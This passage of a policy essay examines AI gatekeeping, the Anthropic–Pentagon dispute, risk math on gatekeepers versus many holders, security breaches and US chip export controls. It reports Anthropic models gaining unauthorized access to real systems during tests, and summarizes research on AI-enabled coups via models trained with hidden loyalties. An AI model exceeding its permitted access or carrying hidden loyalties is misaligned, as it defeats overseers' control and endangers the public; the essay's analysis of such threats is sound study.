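Anthropic's other dispute with the government was over how the government itself might use AI. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Officials more often worry about such risks from suppliers with ties to hostile states.

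Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on October 13 the company sought a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

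The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Szabo makes almost exactly this point when he argues that trusting a party means being vulnerable to it. The worry is fair, since an army would not want a supplier to change how a weapon behaved during a war. But every company that hosts or updates a closed model has the same ability, so this reasoning, taken alone, would let the Pentagon designate any of them. Anthropic stood out mainly because it had stated its conditions openly.

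The Pentagon also had milder options. It could have bought from another supplier, or insisted on a fixed copy of the model running on its own computers. Mowshowitz recounts that Google DeepMind signed a Pentagon contract despite a protest letter from 600 employees. Since at least one other supplier was willing, the Pentagon had less need to label the first one a danger.

Nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the American military, and people who fear corporate power may dislike that it tried. But Buterin values the refusals of soldiers and officials as a check on governments, and a company that declines to supply mass surveillance provides a similar check. Companies will refuse less often if the government can punish them for it, but a handful of executives will gain a say over national defence if it can't. Companies and the state can restrain each other's gatekeeping here, so it is hard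 to call either one simply the abuser.

### Who controls the companies

OpenAI's crisis in 2023, which Buterin cites as a warning, shows that formal control can give little real power. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and most held no stake in the company that might have led them to put profit first. When they dismissed him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

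Buterin objects to the power the directors had, but someone who wanted to restrain OpenAI could say they had too *little*, since the staff and an investor overruled them. The outcome depended on OpenAI's need for its employees. A walkout would threaten a company much less if its AI could do the employees' work.

Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public is meant to divide control more durably. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the October 26 filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders get almost no say. The co-founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for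 90 days.

This should protect Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners on safety, because investors can't outvote the founders. It offers much less protection against the founders. The trust could in principle use its board majority against them, but if the staff sided with the founders, it would face the same problem that defeated OpenAI's directors. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its value depends on how difficult that is. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens one motive for abuse. But they can keep their voting power after giving the money away, and people have wanted power for reasons other than money.

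### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how someone who controls AI could use it to take control of a country. Like Buterin, they start from the fact that anyone seizing power has needed human helpers, who could refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems that matched human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack could replace many of these helpers.

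Suppose each person whose help a plotter needs has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6% with 100 helpers (0.95¹⁰⁰) and about 77% with five. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how replacing human helpers could make a plot much less likely to be exposed.

Davidson and his co-authors worry that whoever runs an institution could make its AI workers loyal to him personally rather than to the law. They also worry that a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later buy, and that this loyalty might survive into new models if the old one helps to build them. Finally, only a small group might have access to the most powerful systems, so nobody else could match its plans or even know what it could do. A president might use loyal military robots to stay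 in office after losing an election, and the head of an AI company might be able to seize power without an official army.

The restrictions of 2026 involved a degree of exclusive access. For about two weeks, an administration chose which outside companies could use GPT-5.6, and under the framework officials may see a new model up to a month before other partners. This is far from a coup, since the lists included private companies and access soon widened. No one has yet used AI to seize a country. But a month's head start would matter more if models improved much faster than they do now. Ball made the related point that a short list of approved users will tend to consist of people and organizations that are already powerful.

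Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the strongest capabilities. Someone needs enough authority to inspect the companies and enforce these measures, so their argument does not support removing all supervision. It applies most strongly to plans such as Aschenbrenner's, in which one side wins a decisive lead, or the consortium that would build superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

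Rules for the AI systems themselves would have limits too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* supports clear prohibitions on misusing government AI but warns that laws always have gaps. An AI that obeys every law could still help someone take more power than legislators intended.

### Would a formal gate have done better?

Anthropic responded to the Fable order by saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan wants frontier AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose actions the public can question. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation over executive measures, because one president can easily undo another's.

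Published criteria would have made it much easier to tell caution from abuse. Ball could not decide whether the Fable order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". There is evidence for each. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and OpenAI received gentler treatment. But the White House also restricted OpenAI, which suggests a real concern about capable models. Anthropic had also reportedly turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the government may have issued the order only because asking had failed. With published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether the jailbreak met them instead of guessing at motives.

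The lack of a formal gate also did not leave companies free. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) compares the situation to a country that has a large drug industry but no drug regulator, and whose officials boast about it. When a frightening drug arrives, that government will act anyway. Mowshowitz expects governments that lose one tool to use whatever tools remain. Washington did this with the Fable order, using a law designed for exports because it had none designed for AI releases. This is a serious problem for opponents of licensing, because defeating a licensing bill may produce a worse gatekeeper instead of none.

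Formality has its own record in these disputes, however, and it is not especially encouraging.

| | Fable order | GPT-5.6 request | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Export-control law | No law cited | Supply-chain law |
| What the company could contest | A binding order, with limited court review | Nothing binding | A formal decision, in two courts |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | About two weeks | Still in force in mid-November |

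The designation gave Anthropic the most legal process and lasted by far the longest. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 ended quickly, probably because so many customers wanted the models back and both companies were too important to ignore. A small company might have waited much longer, with nobody powerful to complain on its behalf. Courts can protect a company without that support, but they work slowly and often defer to the government on national security.

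An independent regulator has also become harder to create. At the end of June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the leaders of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz quotes an analysis by Ben Rossen, who points out that if an AI commission had the power to license models or order pauses, Congress could no longer protect its heads from dismissal. Ball's private auditors would partly solve this problem because a president could not simply fire them, though he could still pressure whoever certifies them.

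The two model restrictions are therefore mainly evidence against informal gatekeeping, because a statute with public criteria, deadlines and appeals would have prevented some of their worst features. The Pentagon case is harder to blame on informality, because the government acted under a statute and had to defend itself before judges, yet could still exclude a company that had asked for limits on surveillance. Buterin's objection is strongest where officials can choose their target, whether or not a law gives them that choice. A published threshold that applied to every company would narrow the choice considerably, but it would not restrain a president willing to dismiss the official who applied it.

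## Is one guarded gate safer than many independent holders?

A gatekeeper that is honest and free of industry influence can still fail. Someone may steal what it guards, its computers may break down, or its staff may make a mistake. Critics call such a gatekeeper a single point of failure, meaning a component whose breakdown, theft or corruption brings down everything that depends on it. Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate*, point out that three American companies control about 63% of the world's cloud capacity, and they would prefer a network of independent operators. They are building such a network, so they have a stake in the argument. Supporters of gates reply that each additional holder of a dangerous technology is another place where something can go wrong, though the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of failure.

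### Weakest links and best shots

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a *weakest-link* good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer systems and illustrates it with a city's defences. Attackers will cross a single wall at its lowest point, but if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

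Keeping a dangerous AI model away from criminals is a weakest-link problem. If 20 companies hold the model, a thief only needs to rob the one with the worst security. Finding a vaccine or a fix for a software flaw is closer to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's success can serve everybody. Keeping a service running is too, since a customer needs only one working provider. Adding holders therefore tends to weaken containment but improve discovery and continuity of service. This difference alone may lead an engineer who has dealt with outages and a biologist who works with dangerous germs to disagree about gatekeepers.

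In Varian's model, however, the number of members doesn't affect how careful they are if they all have the same costs and benefits. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows if the new members vary, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. A minimum security standard could therefore remove some of the danger of having many holders without reducing their number.

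He also finds that making people pay for any damage they cause does not generally produce enough care in a weakest-link system. Courts have to define adequate care and hold liable those who fall short. This complicates Buterin's preference for liability over gates, because somebody would still have to decide how much security an AI company owes the public. Best-shot goods are a problem for supporters of decentralization too. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide these goods most severely, so we can't count on one of many independent actors to pay for the vaccine.

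### Well-meaning holders who disagree

Holders can cause a disaster without being careless or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

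The effect is large even in small groups. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) fits this pattern closely. If 19 companies decide that models like theirs are too dangerous to publish but the twentieth disagrees and publishes its own, such a model becomes public anyway.

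A single decision-maker would help, and Bostrom and his co-authors show that it hardly matters who it is. If everyone let the tallest member decide, the group would no longer lean toward acting, but nothing would protect it from that member's own mistakes. The same is true of an AI gatekeeper. A majority vote does better. Under the assumptions above, five people acting separately would produce a mistaken action 58% of the time, the tallest alone 16% and a majority vote about 3%. The 3% figure assumes that the voters' errors are independent and that the outvoted members comply. American microbiologists made a similar collective decision by consensus in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines.

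Members can also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by acting only when the benefits look large. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues this against people who treat the curse as a flaw of every group. In one version of the model, four people should each act only if their estimate of the benefit is above 1, rather than above zero. An AI company could apply this caution to its own releases, but a company that badly wants to release something is the least likely to do so.

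*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and history gives it some support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that progress has often come from mavericks, but suspect people remember successes better than failures. Most past mavericks could also do only limited damage, so their record is a poor guide to technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

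The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. A brake on AI that needed everyone's consent would therefore probably be used too little.

### How many holders are as risky as one gatekeeper?

The formula that applied to Bostrom's easy bomb, 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, also allows a rough comparison between one gatekeeper and *N* independent holders who each have a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. As a purely illustrative example, if *p* is 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 1% for 10 holders and 63% for 1,000.

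Suppose that a single gatekeeper has a 5% chance each year of failing just as badly. About 51 holders, each with a 0.1% annual risk, would be equally risky together, because 0.999 to the power of 51 is about 0.95. The gatekeeper is therefore safer only if there would otherwise be more than about 51 holders. If better defences cut each holder's risk to 0.001%, the break-even point rises to about 5,100.

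With the original numbers, a handful of frontier companies would be safer than one consortium building superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Giving a dangerous model to thousands of people would be much riskier than guarding it. So the calculation can count against both a monopoly and open release. But nobody has measured the risk from the gatekeeper or from the holders, and the break-even point depends almost entirely on the ratio of those two risks.

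The comparison also favors the gatekeeper by assuming that it replaces the holders. If a regulator licensed five companies, those companies would still hold models. If licensing didn't make them safer, the total yearly risk would be about 5.5%, higher than the risk from the five companies alone. The risk also depends on how long the gate must last. A 5% yearly risk adds up to about 10% over two years and 40% over ten, so a temporary gate is much easier to justify than a permanent one.

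Holders' failures may not be independent. Suppose half of each holder's 0.1% risk comes from a shared cause that would hit every holder at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. Failures would then cluster in fewer years, and the break-even point would rise to about 100 holders. If all 1,000 holders always failed together, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be 0.1% instead of 63%.

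Correlated failures would make the bad years far worse. Correlation also undermines the best-shot advantage of having many holders, which is that only one of them needs to work. Three independent providers that are each down 1% of the time will all be down together one millionth of the time. If they share a weakness, they may all be down together 1% of the time. A shared weakness can also raise the risk of failure, because an attacker who finds it once can use it everywhere.

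Whether the harm is permanent changes the answer even more. If the world recovers from nine out of ten of the gatekeeper's failures but never from a holder's catastrophe, five holders pose the same risk of permanent harm as the gatekeeper. If instead a gatekeeper's failure means a lasting dictatorship and the world recovers from nine out of ten of the holders' catastrophes, it takes about 510 holders to match that risk.

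| Illustrative assumption | Holders as risky as one gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper fails 5% of the time each year, each holder 0.1% | 51 |
| Defences cut each holder's risk to 0.001% | 5,100 |
| Half of each holder's risk comes from a cause they all share | About 100 |
| Only a tenth of the gatekeeper's failures are permanent, and all of the holders' are | 5 |
| All of the gatekeeper's failures are permanent, and only a tenth of the holders' are | 510 |

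Two people who agree on how often things go wrong can therefore get results that differ by a factor of about 100, depending on which harm they fear would last.

### Breakdowns, thefts and intrusions

Cloud outages are the easiest failures to study. On the night of October 19, 2025, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, deleted the internet addresses of a Northern Virginia database service that many other services depended on. Customers had problems for about fourteen and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* describes the fault as a single point of failure and notes that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

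Amazon had tried to avoid this. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program in separate locations kept the addresses up to date, so that one could fail without harm. But the copies' work was not independent, because they all followed a single series of plans. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date. That left an empty record, which the software could not repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

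Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other systems took much longer. Amazon's management system must keep renewing short leases on its physical servers, and it can't start new jobs on a server whose lease has lapsed. Many leases lapsed during the outage, and when the system tried to restore them all, they expired again before it could finish. The engineers had no set procedure for this. Jobs already running were unaffected, but proposals to make AI chips renew a digital licence could face a similar problem, since restarting a huge fleet may be harder than stopping it.

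The damage was temporary, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them. AWS publishes a summary of each outage with broad effects and promises to keep it available for at least five years, so outsiders can estimate how often AWS has major outages. AI gatekeepers have no comparable record, which is one reason the 5% above is only a guess.

Theft is more worrying for an AI company, because its most valuable possessions are files. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had seen only a limited set of sales, personnel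 and IT systems, and that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic also said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or users' conversations.

Both companies have reasons to slant the story, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic's business depends on trust. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days failing to break into the company's own software before getting in through another firm's business software. Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem can therefore arise within a single holder. Even a single gatekeeper relies on suppliers, contractors and employees, and attackers can choose which of them to target.

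A supplier may also have been the weak point in an earlier case that involved a model directly. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview unready for general release and had given it only to selected organizations. About a week later, according to Techopedia, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. People familiar with the matter said there was no evidence that the problem had spread further. Carelessness is also a risk. Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had left unpublished drafts open to anyone who knew how to request them, apparently because its publishing system made files public by default.

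Insiders are harder to keep out. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Companies know they can't stop every insider. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes an Anthropic policy that excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the threats one level of its protections was meant to handle. A central gatekeeper would be a more tempting target for spies than any one company. But if ten companies held the same model, there would be ten sets of employees to watch.

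These cases show that central holders often fail, but none of the known failures released a frontier model's weights. The cases are stronger evidence that determined people can get inside than that a gate is useless. They also come only from companies that disclosed a problem or had one exposed, so nobody can tell from them how many thefts went unnoticed.

Dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan carries a different risk. Most of the company's equipment was running again within days of a strong earthquake in April 2024, but a war or blockade could stop supplies for years, because new factories take that long to build and equip. Existing chips would keep running the AI the world already had, and some people who want AI to slow down might see the disruption as an advantage. Supporters of chip controls have more reason to worry about the factories being captured intact, since whoever took them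 would also control the chokepoint. ASML's machines in the factories can reportedly be disabled remotely, which would prevent this but would also cut off the supply of chips.

### What a company can take back

A company that hosts its own model can respond to a failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training while it improved its monitoring, and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

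A developer that has published its model's weights cannot withdraw them. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not find or delete private copies. A developer also cannot force anyone to install a safer version. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after release, a company that hosts the model itself can block that ability the same day, while one that has published the weights can only warn people. Anthropic could not have switched Fable off in June 2026 if it had published the weights.

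A published model stays available permanently, but it may become less dangerous as newer models help defenders, if defences keep up. Central control can also fail permanently, because a thief who steals a company's weights can publish them, and rulers who use a gate to entrench themselves may not give up control of it. An outage like Amazon's is a mild example of central failure, so opponents of gatekeepers should not rely on it too much when their real fear is dictatorship.

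### Are many users of a few models independent?

The calculation above counts holders, but a thousand businesses may all use the same three models. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets one disease destroy the whole harvest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. Their main result, as summarized in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments, because everyone makes the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested the effect of sharing components in practice and found that sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out everywhere, while the results for sharing a model were mixed and depended on how users adapted it.

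Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

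Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had each picked a quarter of applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75^20). When the models ranked them, around 20% got none. Some of that gap is reasonable, since employers should agree about clearly unsuitable people. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low can't count on the next model to rank them correctly.

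The same problem affects safety checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given them itself. A company that uses one AI to monitor another may therefore have less protection than it would expect from two separate systems.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how researchers measure monoculture among models. Two students who both fail the hardest questions on an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the apparent excess agreement among models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess agreement practically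 disappeared, because any question those models all missed was rated as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't yet show whether the models share a monoculture or merely find the same questions difficult.

Why models fail together matters less for reliability than for choosing a remedy. If every model fails on the same hard case, the backups fail too, whatever the reason. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a buyer may be able to get diversity without losing accuracy. But if the case is hard for every model, buying from another company won't help, and the backup has to be a person or a different kind of test.

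Whether users count as independent also depends on what goes wrong. If a model has a hidden flaw, a thousand businesses using it are closer to one holder than to a thousand, and a company that hosts the model can fix the flaw for all of them. If the danger is deliberate misuse, the users are independent, because sharing a model doesn't give them the same motives. Open weights have the drawbacks of both cases, since every copy has the same flaws, nobody can repair them all, and each new user might want to cause harm. But they remove the risk that one company's outage or one official's order will cut everybody off, which is the failure critics of gatekeepers usually have in mind.

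## Do chip controls still hold back what they are meant to?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. Four years later, Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, yet their best models trail by only a few months. Supporters of the controls usually cite the first fact and critics the second. Both are true, so judging the controls depends largely on how the two facts are related.

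### From selling chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the controls. Its first rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and went on selling otherwise similar chips to China, including the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the rule covered those chips too. It also extended its licence requirements for chip-making equipment, which had applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

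In its last week, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide and for the trained parameters of some closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Most of the requirements would have started on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers each application individually, provided that American buyers have enough of the chips and an independent party in the United States has tested them, among other conditions listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

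Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting chips in other countries' data centers, which no rule clearly forbade. A new BIS rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and says it brings remote access into line with the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the figures it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit figures, or 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data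 centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so most of the rule's effects have yet to appear.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears chips may be diverted, though it exempts qualifying American companies. It also abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the special category for model weights. The government can still restrict a particular model under export law, as it did with Fable in June, but its standing controls now mostly cover hardware.

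Many members of Congress want stricter limits written into law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which also targets renting, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Another bill would make chips report their location. In early December 2026, lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval for tighter controls that they were considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. A law would at least be steadier than the current rules, which officials have tightened, loosened and retightened within two years. These changes make the rules' effects hard to measure and give companies a reason to stockpile.

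### How far behind China's hardware is

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the center's capacity. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and worked out how much heat the computers inside could give off. They excluded one group of buildings with too little cooling for AI servers, which run much hotter than ordinary ones. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the other buildings.

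The estimate for Horinger was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Comparing two sites is a rough way to compare two countries, since China could have many medium-sized data centers instead of a few giant ones. But production figures show a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output would provide about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. The paper projects that Huawei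 will stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Somala and Bye blame the controls for much of this. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the lithography machines it would need to pack transistors as tightly as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips and wiring 8,192 of them into one system, compared with the 72 that Nvidia links in a rack. Distant chips in such a system exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones, so linking more chips only partly makes up for weak ones.

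The estimate of four years is plausible. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 25-fold growth would take about three and a half years.

Chinese customers notice the shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home. In November, free users of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into daily caps and had their long conversations cut off. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, links the new limits to scarce computing power.

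The remote-access rule could make this worse. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expect the gap to grow to a year or longer if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing. This is the most direct evidence that the rule could slow a leading developer, but it is a forecast by anonymous sources about a worst case, and Moonshot may still get licences or find chips at home.

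### Smuggling, Huawei's customers and rare earths

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the low end, smuggling would hardly matter, but 140,000 chips would exceed Horinger's entire capacity if most were as powerful as an H100. In one of the larger known cases, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

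Some leakage comes from unclear rules. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even if it takes delivery outside China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS restated this in guidance in May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and people were unsure what else had lapsed. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end chips.

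The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, hit persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the finished model. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Critics warn that export controls create a competitor for Nvidia, and the controls are probably helping to create one. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand does little for it until SMIC can make more chips.

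China's retaliation in 2025 did more to change American policy. In April, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them, and some carmakers halted production for lack of magnets. At the end of September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, China announced much wider rare earth controls, which covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. In the truce that followed, each side suspended its newest measure for a year.

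China used its chokepoint in rare earths to make the United States back down on another. Washington kept its main chip controls, and because tariffs were part of the same bargain, it is hard to say how much the rare earths achieved alone. Still, China has a hub and a government with authority over it, which is all that Farrell and Newman's theory requires.

### Short of chips but three months behind

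*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better model, so the average lag depends on how often Moonshot releases models. If it released one every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release, the average lag would be five months. With a year between releases, it would be eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,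 puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

Other measures give a longer lag than Raschka's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one in cybersecurity. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against relying on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark suits the models of its own time. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a score privately long before they release a model. But all of these estimates are far below four years.

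Part of the explanation is that the 25-fold gap compares everything Nvidia and Huawei make in a year. Nvidia's chips go to many companies, which use a lot of them to serve customers. A Chinese developer needs only enough for one good training run, and it may have rented Nvidia chips abroad or bought them before the rules tightened. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, 25 times the compute lowers the error by only about 15%.

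Better methods help too, but not enough to explain such a short lag. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14) between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer with 25 times less compute would need about three years to match what the leader can do today. If its compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would still need about 20 months. Chinese developers lag by much less than that, so they must be getting compute or knowledge from somewhere else.

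Chinese developers get some of their knowledge from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This avoids much of the expensive work of discovering good answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

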